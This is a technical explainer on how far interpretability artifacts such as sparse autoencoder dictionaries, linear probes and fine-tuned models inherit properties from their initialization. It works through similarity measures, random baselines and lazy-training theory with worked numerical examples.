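# How much of a learned interpretability artifact is inherited from its initialization

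## Dictionaries, probes, fine-tuned models and what each starts from

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. Much of it relies on objects that researchers produce by training. A researcher may fit a dictionary of directions to a network's internal activity, train a small classifier to read one property from that activity, or compare a model that has been trained further with the model it came from. The dictionary, the classifier and the further-trained model are all interpretability artifacts.

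Training adjusts existing numbers, so every artifact has starting values, called its initialization, which are either random or left by earlier training. If a researcher reports that a dictionary contains a direction for legal language, part of that direction may come from what the network learned about law, and part may be left over from the random vector it started as.

### Weights, activations and gradient descent

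A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Layer after layer then transforms these vectors. In its simplest form a layer computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $W$ a grid of numbers that multiplies it, $b$ an offset (the bias), and $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $W$ and $b$ are the weights. They stay the same whatever text the model reads. The result $h$ is an activation, and it changes with every text.

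Training chooses the weights. It needs a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly, and it needs the gradient of that loss, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over. If $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps and $\eta$ for the step size, then $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, and adding up $T$ steps gives

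$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The start $\theta_0$ enters this formula in two ways. It is one of the terms, so if the steps add up to little, the trained weights are mostly the initial ones. The first step also starts from $\theta_0$, so $\theta_0$ influences every later gradient in the sum. Optimizers used in practice rescale the steps, but the start still matters in both ways.

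A computer generates "random" numbers from a formula, and the seed is the number that starts it, so the same seed gives the same numbers. A seed may fix the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or both. When a paper compares runs "with different seeds", the runs can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the initial weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

The single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, since one of them often responds to several unrelated things. A popular hypothesis is that the network writes each activation as a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large stock, with more directions in the stock than the activation has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to learn the stock. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version, which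 for an activation $h$ has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The vector $z$ is the sparse code. It has one entry for each dictionary item, and most entries should be zero on any given token. Each unit $i$ of the code has an encoder vector, row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when the unit fires. It also has a decoder vector, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which the unit adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$ in proportion to how strongly it fires. On the word "bonjour", the reconstruction might be 3.1 times decoder vector 17 plus 0.8 times decoder vector 402, plus the bias.

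Many people call these units features. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls them latents, to distinguish what the SAE learned from the concepts that the language model supposedly represents. "Latent" is the better word here because a unit may depend partly on its random initialization.

The SAE's loss has two parts:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

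The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code on each token.

With the sparsity penalty in place, an SAE could shrink its code and lengthen its decoder vectors to compensate, which would lower its loss without making the code any sparser. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every decoder vector at length one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A decoder vector can then inherit only its direction from its initialization.

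That direction is usually random. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from its interpretability team, points each decoder vector in a random direction, copies the same directions into the encoder, and sets the biases to zero. Gao and colleagues also start the encoder as a copy of the decoder, which is one of their two main defences against dead latents, meaning latents that stop firing. A latent that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it has no gradient under the plain loss and its vectors keep their random initial values. Unless training includes a term to revive such latents, some of a dictionary can match its initialization only because those latents never fired.

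Not every SAE starts blind to the data. The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) keeps random decoder vectors but sets each latent's encoder bias after looking at a sample of activations, so that all latents fire equally often at the outset. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) places the initial directions inside the subspace that the activations actually occupy. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) goes furthest. Its method picks as many real activations $x$ as there are latents, subtracts their mean $\mu$, and mixes each with a random vector $r$:

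$$w = s\,(x - \mu) + (1 - s)\,r,$$

with $s = 0.8$ for SAEs. The vector $w$ becomes the latent's encoder vector and its decoder vector. A latent that hardly moves from such a start is still close to something the network produced while reading text, so nobody could call it random. An SAE can even start from another SAE. Barez and colleagues describe a method called SAE-Track, which follows a network through its training and starts the dictionary for each saved copy of the network from the dictionary for the copy before, so that the latents stay matched.

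### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that someone trains to read a named property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: they take a reading and leave the network alone. A linear probe computes

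$$\hat y = g(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is a single vector $w$, and $g$ squeezes the number $w^\top h + b$ into a probability between 0 and 1. The training data are pairs of activations and labels. Probes have practical uses beyond research, for example in monitoring a deployed model, where the verdict has to cover a whole text. The simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages $w^\top h$ over all the tokens.

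Software for logistic regression, the usual yes-or-no probe, commonly starts $w$ at zero. A probe built from the linear layer in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, starts with small random weights instead. For activations with $d$ numbers, PyTorch draws each weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, or between $-1/64$ and $1/64$ when $d$ is 4,096.

A linear probe's initialization probably matters less than an SAE's. Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear classifier with the standard loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. An SAE's loss is not convex, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, say this is why different random initializations can produce different latents from the same data. The difference-in-means probe, which *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) considers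 alongside logistic regression, computes its direction without an initialization, by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's.

### Fine-tuned models

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which is pretraining, and then usually train it further on something narrower, such as conversations or computer code. That second stage is fine-tuning. It is ordinary gradient descent, except that it begins at the pretrained weights $W_0$:

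$$W = W_0 + \Delta W.$$

A fine-tuned model becomes an interpretability artifact when someone compares its internals with those of its base, the model before fine-tuning, to find out what changed. Barez and colleagues call this model diffing and say it is of interest because many worrying behaviors, such as flattering the user, arise during fine-tuning.

In full fine-tuning every entry of $\Delta W$ can change. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as the update. In the notation of *AILoRA* (2025),

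$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $r$ is the small inner dimension of the two matrices and $\alpha$ a scaling factor. The matrix $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. Their product is therefore zero, and the model begins exactly at its pretrained weights. A random draw is hiding in there all the same. Two LoRA runs with different seeds start as the same model, but with different matrices $A$, so their first steps can lead in different directions.

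Researchers usually treat what an SAE inherits from its initialization as contamination, but they fine-tune a pretrained model in order to build on what it inherits, because the pretrained weights contain nearly all of the model's knowledge. Inheritance becomes a problem in fine-tuning when a researcher credits the fine-tuning with something the base model already had.

### The network's own start

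A dictionary or a probe has two initializations behind it: its own and that of the network whose activations it is trained on. Rerunning an SAE with a new seed changes only the dictionary's initialization, so whatever the network kept from its own initialization passes into both dictionaries. The two dictionaries can therefore agree perfectly and still share properties that would not appear with a second network pretrained from different random weights. Most researchers work with one released copy of a large model and cannot vary the network's initialization.

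An untrained network's random weights still turn different texts into different activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a linear probe can recover many properties of the input from these activations.

The claim that an artifact "reflects the data" can refer to the text that the researcher ran through the network to collect activations, to the network's learned weights, or, for a probe, to the labels. The weights hold what pretraining extracted from a different and far larger body of text. A latent that fires on French may exist because French words differ from English ones, which would leave traces in the activations of an untrained network too, or because pretraining built a representation of French. A probe for French also has labels that mark which sentences are French, and it can learn the distinction from them even if the network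 makes no use of it. Someone who wants to understand the network is usually interested only in the learned weights, and a good score alone doesn't show that the weights were responsible for it.

### Three questions about a start

"How much did the artifact inherit?" is really several questions. The invented cases below keep them apart.

Closeness is how little the trained weights differ from the initial ones. For example, a decoder vector that starts as a random direction and turns by five degrees during training has stayed close to its initialization.

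Part of a trained artifact depends on the initialization if a different initialization would have changed it. Suppose someone trains two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial vectors. If one dictionary has a latent for cooking ingredients and the other spreads ingredients over several latents, then the ingredients latent depends on the initialization.

The sufficiency of a random start is about scores. Suppose someone draws all the decoder vectors at random, forbids them to change, trains the rest of the SAE, and finds that written descriptions of its latents predict their firing as well as they do for an ordinary SAE. On that score a random start was enough. (A fine-tuned model does not start at random, so the nearest equivalent is whether the base model would have scored as well.)

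It is tempting to treat an answer to one of these as an answer to the others, and small calculations show why that fails.

Training can turn a random unit into a good detector while barely changing its weights. For example, a unit might add up 10,000 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, with weights that also start at random as $+1$ or $-1$. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum is typically about 100 in size. If every weight then shifts by 0.05 in the direction that matches one particular input pattern, no weight changes by more than 5%, but the response to that pattern rises by $10{,}000 \times 0.05 = 500$, while the response to an unrelated pattern moves by about 5. The unit is now a good detector entirely because of the small change. Theorists call training that fits the data with such slight movement of the weights lazy training. Another random start would have given quite different weights but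 nearly the same detector, so one has to say whether the weights or the behaviour is supposed to depend on the start.

Initialization can also determine the final artifact even when training changes it a lot. For example, suppose a single weight $w$ has the loss $(w^2 - 100)^2$, which is zero at $w = 10$ and at $w = -10$. Gradient descent with small steps takes a start at $1$ to $10$ and a start at $-1$ to $-10$. The weight grows tenfold in each run, but the sign of its starting value determines which solution it reaches. Both solutions have the same loss, so comparing losses would not reveal this dependence. The starting values were also poor solutions themselves, each with a loss of 9,801.

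The loss $(w - 3)^2$ gives the opposite case. A run that starts at 2.9 barely moves before ending at 3, but its endpoint doesn't depend on its start, since a run from $-50$ also ends at 3.

Suppose a probe is trained on labels from coin flips, with a slight penalty on large weights so that its loss has a single minimum. Training leads to the same probe from every start, though that probe may be far from all of them. On new text it is right half the time, as is a probe with random weights. The random probe does as well as the trained one only because there was nothing to learn. Trained and random artifacts can also tie on a real property if the score is too lenient to distinguish them, in which case the tie mainly reflects the score rather than the artifact.

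## How to measure closeness to a starting point

There are several ways to put a number on closeness, and they can disagree badly about the same weights.

### Angles and distances

The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For one decoder vector, $u$ is the initial vector and $v$ the trained one. For a whole layer, $u$ and $v$ are the initial and trained weights, each flattened into a single vector. *Layer rotation* (2018) tracks $1-\cos$ for each layer during training, and *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) uses the resulting curve to find when fast early learning gives way to refinement. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) applies the measure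 only to weights that multiply a layer's inputs, not to biases. Leaving out biases would matter in an SAE, because a latent's encoder bias helps determine when it fires.

Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so a vector that doubles in size keeps a cosine of 1 with its start. The relative weight change does register the doubling, as a change of 100 percent:

$$\frac{\lVert W_T-W_0\rVert_F}{\lVert W_0\rVert_F}.$$

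Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For vectors of length one, each measure can be computed from the other, since $\lVert v-v_0\rVert^2=2-2\cos(v,v_0)$. But a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees and a relative change of 63 percent, so the same dictionary could look nearly unchanged or heavily changed depending on which number a paper reports. Neither measure works for weights that start at zero, such as LoRA's matrix $B$, because both formulas would divide by zero.

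Both measures can also hide where the change happened. If all decoder vectors have length one, the cosine between a flattened decoder and its start is the average of the latents' cosines. An average of 0.9 could mean that every latent turned by 26 degrees, or that a tenth of them are now perpendicular to their starts and the rest never moved.

### What a vector can reach at cosine 0.8

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs whose decoder vectors must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starts. That sounds like very little room to learn anything. But a unit vector $v$ at cosine 0.8 to its start $v_0$ has the form

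$$v=0.8\,v_0+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v_0$. The squares 0.64 and 0.36 add up to 1, so 36 percent of the vector's squared length is new, and its cosine with $u$ is 0.6. Any direction perpendicular to the start can serve as $u$.

Whether 0.6 is a lot depends on what random vectors would reach. Fix a target direction and draw a random unit vector in $n$ dimensions. Its cosine with the target is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, and the probability that the cosine exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among $m$ such vectors, the expected number that exceed $t$ is therefore at most $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$. Setting this to 1 gives roughly the cosine that the best of the $m$ vectors reaches by luck:

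$$t^*=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

For the Gemma 2 dictionaries in that experiment, $m$ is 73,728 and $n$ is 2,304, so $\ln m\approx 11.2$ and $t^*\approx\sqrt{22.4/2304}\approx 0.10$. This slightly overestimates the typical best match, which is nearer 0.09, because the formula starts from an upper bound. The chance that any of 73,728 random vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more with a given direction is below $10^{-175}$. So a latent can match a new direction at six times the null baseline and still count as "close" to its starting point.

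Korznikov and colleagues use the same bound to argue that their constrained latents are very unlikely to align with arbitrary features beyond what the initialization gives them by chance. They put in $t=0.8$ and get a probability of about $10^{-316}$. That is a bound on the probability that some latent could point *exactly* at a given target without breaking the constraint. Partial alignment is far easier. The latent that happens to lie nearest to the target starts at a cosine of about 0.1, and if it turns toward the target as far as it may, it reaches

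$$0.1\times0.8+0.995\times0.6\approx0.68.$$

Researchers who compare dictionaries often count 0.7 as a match. The bound is correct, but it does not support the stronger claim about alignment.

Agreement between runs is possible too. Suppose a latent in one SAE starts at $a$ and a latent in another starts at $b$, perpendicular to $a$. Training could move the first to $0.8a+0.6b$ and the second to $0.6a+0.8b$. Each still has cosine 0.8 with its own start, and their cosine with each other is 0.96. A dictionary can therefore stay close to its start without depending much on it. (Whether training really moves latents this way is an empirical question that the geometry can't settle.)

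The null baseline assumes that unrelated vectors spread evenly over all $n$ dimensions. If the vectors in both dictionaries lie in the same 200 dimensions, $n$ is effectively 200 and the baseline for 73,728 vectors rises to 0.33. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the formula gives 0.40. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore be worthless as evidence in that test, though it would be strong evidence in another experiment. A stricter baseline draws the random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, which is also one of the two ways Korznikov and colleagues initialize their SAEs.

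### A 10 percent change to a matrix

For whole matrices there is a further option, which is to compare their main directions. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top.$$

The input directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions $u_i$. The matrix sends $v_i$ to $u_i$ and stretches it by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, is the most the matrix can stretch any vector.

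A 1000 by 1000 matrix of independent standard normal entries has a Frobenius norm of about 1,000, because its million squared entries average about 1. Its largest singular value is only about $\sqrt{1000}+\sqrt{1000}\approx63$, a standard result that *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) also uses. Suppose we add $100\,uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are random unit vectors. This addition has rank one, meaning it has a single nonzero singular value, and both that value and its Frobenius norm are 100. The relative weight change is only 10 percent, but the added direction is now the strongest in the matrix.

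*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) gives the exact limits for large matrices. For a square $n$ by $n$ matrix like this one and an added piece of size $\theta$ above $\sqrt n$, the top singular value becomes $\theta+n/\theta$, here 110. The squared cosine between the new top output direction and $u$ is $1-n/\theta^2$, here 0.9. If the same 10 percent had gone into independent noise on every entry, the top singular value would have risen from about 63.2 to 63.6.

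Gradient descent tends to produce the concentrated kind of change. Yang and colleagues show that a gradient step on a single example is a rank-one matrix aligned with the activation that entered the layer. With larger batches, they still measured an effective rank below 10, out of a possible 300. In the example, the added piece shifts an output of length 32 by about 3 on a random input of length one, but by 100 on the input $v$. Yang and colleagues conclude that whether the weights of a wide network move "negligibly" depends on the norm. A rank-one $n$ by $n$ update with the same spectral norm as a random initial matrix has a Frobenius norm smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt n$, so when $n$ is 10,000 its Frobenius norm is around 1 percent of the initial matrix's.

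Researchers who study fine-tuning compare singular vectors directly. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call a singular vector of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the pretrained matrix falls below a chosen threshold. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, extend the random-matrix result to real pretrained matrices by computing the critical size of an update from those matrices' measured singular values. Even when they held the norm of the updates equal, layers with updates above the critical size accounted for up to 240 times more forgetting than layers with updates below it.

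Spectral comparison can also mislead. In the Gaussian example, the critical size is $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$, so a rank-one change of size 30 barely changes the top singular value or its vectors, even though it adds a vector about as long as the original output when the input is $v$. A direction can also have a low cosine with every old singular vector and still lie in their span, as Shuttleworth and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a vector spread evenly over 1,000 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.03 with each of them.

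There is also trouble when two singular values are nearly equal, because a tiny change to the matrix can then rotate their singular vectors a long way within the plane they share. It is safer to compare subspaces. If the columns of $U_k$ and $U_k'$ are the top $k$ output directions before and after training, the overlap

$$\frac1k\,\lVert U_k^\top U_k'\rVert_F^2$$

is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/n$ for random ones.

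*VeFA* (2025) raises a more basic objection to comparing singular vectors by cosine. Reordering a network's neurons changes the cosines but not the network's behaviour, so a drop in cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot anything. This is a serious problem when comparing two networks trained separately, but probably a much smaller one when comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, because fine-tuning starts with the neurons in the base model's order.

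### Similarity of activations

One way around reordering is to compare what the weights do. Run the same $N$ texts through two networks and collect the activations in two matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text. After subtracting each column's mean, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

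One measure does not change when the neurons of either network are reordered or rotated. Another finds each text's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear in both sets. Such scores depend on the choice of texts, so two networks that differ only on legal documents will look identical on recipes.

Similarity scores can also be surprisingly high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline" in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Linear CKA between two unrelated sets of independent Gaussian activations is about $d/(N+d)$, where $d$ is the number of activations per text and $N$ is the number of texts. With 4,096 activations per text and 1,000 texts, that is 0.80. The neighbour measure has a much lower chance level of $k/(N-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, or 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 texts. Reporting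 the best-matching pair of layers inflates any of these scores further, because it takes the highest score from many pairs, such as 1,024 for two 32-layer networks.

They correct for this by shuffling the rows of $Y$, so that the texts no longer correspond, and recomputing the score many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time. The calibrated score is zero unless the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses 500 shuffles per pair of models and a 5 percent significance level. When Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to earlier reports that large models converge on similar representations, the convergence in measures like CKA largely disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

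Shuffling tests only whether two networks are related at all, and any two networks that process the same texts probably are, even if one is untrained. To show that a network stayed near its own starting point, we would also need to show that it resembles that starting point more than it resembles a different random one.

The activations of SAE latents need a separate comparison from their decoder vectors. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure how far two latents fire together by

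$$\rho(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}},$$

where $h_j$ is how strongly latent $j$ fires. They prove that this can be 0 when the decoder cosine is 1, and 1 when the decoder cosine is 0, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. The first case is easy to picture: two latents add the same direction but fire on different texts. By the same reasoning, a decoder vector can stay exactly at its random start while changes in the encoder give the latent an entirely new set of texts to fire on. Effects on the model's output are a third matter, since two latents with perpendicular decoder vectors can change the output in the same way.

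### Pairing the latents of two runs

Comparing a latent with its own initial vector requires no matching, because latent 17 at the end of training developed from vector 17 at the beginning. Latents from runs with different initial weights do need matching, because their numbering is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling the rows of an SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way gives an SAE that computes the same function, though the two would look unrelated if compared index by index.

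Paulo and Belrose therefore use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Nearest-neighbour matching is simpler and cheaper. Each latent takes whichever latent in the other dictionary is most similar, even if another has already taken it. Suppose the first dictionary's two latents have these cosines with the second's:

| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
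|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Latent A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching matches both A1 and A2 to B1, for an average of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm must also use B2, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. A1 loses its best match, and the average falls to 0.55. Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on the direction of the comparison. Starting from the second dictionary gives an average of 0.6.

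The choice between the two rules seems to matter little in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that both give the same value for the vast majority of latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, matched by nearest neighbour and then checked with the Hungarian algorithm. The two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranked training methods by consistency across seeds and got the same order when matching by activations as when matching by decoder vectors, although the matched pairs could still differ.

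The rule for what counts as a match varies more. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues require only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports results under both a strict and a loose rule, and uses absolute cosines, so opposite directions also count as similar. Percentages of shared latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

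The cutoff of 0.7 is a convention, and it is well above the null baseline, which is about 0.16 for an SAE with 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, the size of one that Paulo and Belrose studied. Latents that miss the cutoff may therefore still be geometrically related, but a cosine above the baseline doesn't show that two latents mean the same thing. One of Paulo and Belrose's pairs has a cosine of 0.27, yet its first latent fires on the stock wording of legal and formal documents, while the second fires on punctuation and short connecting words.

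## What theory says about lazy training and probes

How far the weights travel in training depends heavily on how much the output changes per unit of weight. A model with two weights is enough to see this. Let

$$f(a,b)=s(ab-1)$$

start at $a=b=1$, where it outputs 0, and train it with squared error until it outputs 1. The formula treats $a$ and $b$ alike, so gradient descent keeps them equal and stops where $s(a^2-1)=1$, which is $a=\sqrt{1+1/s}$. For $s=1$ each weight ends at 1.41, a move of 41 percent. For $s=100$ each ends at 1.005, a move of half a percent. The fit is the same.

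### Following the tangent

Near its starting weights, the model is approximately linear in those weights, with $f\approx s(a-1)+s(b-1)$. Solving this linearization for an output of 1 gives $a=b=1+1/(2s)$. For $s=1$, both weights are 1.5 and the real model outputs 1.25, so the linearization is a poor guide. For $s=100$, both weights are 1.005 and the real model outputs 1.0025, which is much closer to the target of 1.

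For a general model with weights $w$ and start $w_0$, the linearization is

$$\bar f(w)=f(w_0)+\nabla f(w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

Every smooth model follows its linearization for the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the two stay together until the end. For squared error and target $y$, they show that this happens when

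$$\kappa=\lVert f(w_0)-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert\nabla^2 f(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla f(w_0)\rVert^2}\ll 1.$$

Training is lazy when the distance to the target times the curvature is small compared with the square of the slope. In the two-weight model, the distance is 1, the curvature is $s$ and the squared slope is $2s^2$, so $\kappa=1/(2s)$, which is 0.5 for $s=1$ and 0.005 for $s=100$. A small $\kappa$ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

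This applies to other models as well as neural networks. Multiplying any model's output by $\alpha$ multiplies the curvature by $\alpha$ and the squared slope by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$, provided the initial output stays near zero. Chizat and colleagues prove that, with zero initial output and a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order $1/\alpha$ and the real and linearized weights differ by only order $1/\alpha^2$. Larger initial weights can have the same effect as increasing $\alpha$. For example, doubling every weight in a network of $q$ ReLU layers without biases multiplies the output by $2^q$.

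Small movement during training means the final weights are close to their initial values, but it doesn't establish how much they depend on those values. The two-weight model also outputs 0 at $a=2$, $b=0.5$. Gradient descent with small steps preserves $a^2-b^2$, because both squares grow at the same rate, so training from this start ends at different weights, though every run ends with the same output. For $s=1$ it ends near $(2.15, 0.93)$, compared with $(1.41, 1.41)$ from the first start. For $s=100$ it ends near $(2.001, 0.505)$.

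### The neural tangent kernel

A gradient step on one example also changes the outputs on others. How much depends on whether the two examples pull on the same weights, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) adds this up over all weights $\theta_p$:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

With squared error, a small gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the output on $x$ by about $-\eta\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)\,(f(x_i)-y_i)$. If the kernel $\Theta$ never changed, training would be linear regression with the initial slopes as fixed features. Normally the kernel changes, because the slopes depend on the weights.

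*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network grow infinitely wide, the neural tangent kernel at initialization converges to a fixed function and stays constant during training. That function depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the particular random draw. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity, a finite training set and a bounded amount of training. The wider the layer, the less each hidden unit's activation changes, but the changes add up across units, much as 10,000 small weight shifts added up to a good detector in the earlier example. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), which studies linear networks, defines lazy learning as learning with a constant kernel.

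With a constant kernel and squared error the whole course of training has a formula. If $f_0$ is the initial function and $f^*$ the target, then after time $t$

$$f_t=f^*+e^{-t\Pi}(f_0-f^*),$$

where $\Pi$ is the operation of averaging with the kernel over the training data. Along a pattern of outputs with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the initial error shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$. At $t=5$ a pattern with eigenvalue 1 has less than 1 percent of its initial error left, and a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 has 95 percent. A run that stops there has inherited most of its second component.

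According to the theorem, in the infinitely wide limit the random draw affects the learned function only through the network's initial output, $f_0$. If a researcher sets $f_0$ to zero, for instance by subtracting it from the network's output, networks with different seeds learn the same function, even though their weights stay as different from one another as they were at the start. The cosine between trained and initial weights would be close to 1, but it would not show whether the outputs depend on the seed.

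Interpretability researchers usually study hidden activations, however, and these can depend heavily on the random initialization. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares small networks trained in the lazy and feature-learning regimes. The lazy networks kept the high-dimensional representation set by their initialization, a random projection of the inputs. The feature-learning networks formed low-dimensional representations and, unlike the lazy ones, handled a region of inputs held out of training. A dictionary trained on a lazy network's activations would probably describe the random projection more than anything the network learned.

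### Width, output scale and feature learning

Feature learning is the alternative, and at a minimum it requires that the hidden activations on a given input change during training. The choice between the two can come down to one exponent. For a two-layer network that sums $m$ random units and multiplies the sum by $\alpha(m)$, Chizat and colleagues bound the average $\kappa$, up to constants, by

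$$m^{-1/2}+\frac{1}{m\,\alpha(m)}.$$

With $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$ and 10,000 units, the bound is 0.02, and it goes to zero as the network widens. With $\alpha=1/m$, the second term is 1 at every width, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. With a smaller multiplier, the weights have to move further to produce the same output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a network of 200 units that learns to copy a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the units' weight vectors grew and clustered around the three target directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss fell.

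Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes both regimes with one exponent, $r$. In a network of width $n$, hidden activation vectors have length about $\sqrt n$, and a gradient step changes them by about $n^r$. Training is well behaved for $r$ between 0 and 1/2. At width 10,000, the vectors have length about 100, and a step changes them by about 1 when $r=0$ and by about 100 when $r=1/2$. The NTK regime is at $r=0$. The maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, is at $r=1/2$. The ratio of the curvature part of the change in output to the linear part is about $n^{2r-1}$, which vanishes as width grows unless $r=1/2$. Karkada concludes that wide models train lazily if and only if they are linearized. The derivation is informal and covers only a three-layer linear network near initialization, though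 a small image classifier behaved as predicted.

Most people use standard parameterization, the default in PyTorch and similar libraries, which is at neither end of this scale. It scales initial weights by layer size and applies one learning rate to every layer. According to older theory, under this default a learning rate above order $1/n$ makes a network of large width $n$ unstable, and at or below $1/n$ feature learning disappears. In practice, the best learning rates fall much more slowly with width, often like $1/\sqrt n$, and the networks do learn features.

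*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) traces the discrepancy to the loss. Under squared error, the gradient grows with the output, so training fails if the output diverges. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, first turns the outputs into probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the gradients stay bounded even if the raw outputs diverge. At learning rates of order $1/\sqrt n$, the hidden layers keep learning features at any width, although the input layer learns less as width grows. The proof assumes infinite width, fully connected networks, plain stochastic gradient descent and a fixed number of steps, but Haas and colleagues found that the predicted learning-rate limits also held well in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Two networks with the same initialization can therefore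 train in different regimes just because their losses differ.

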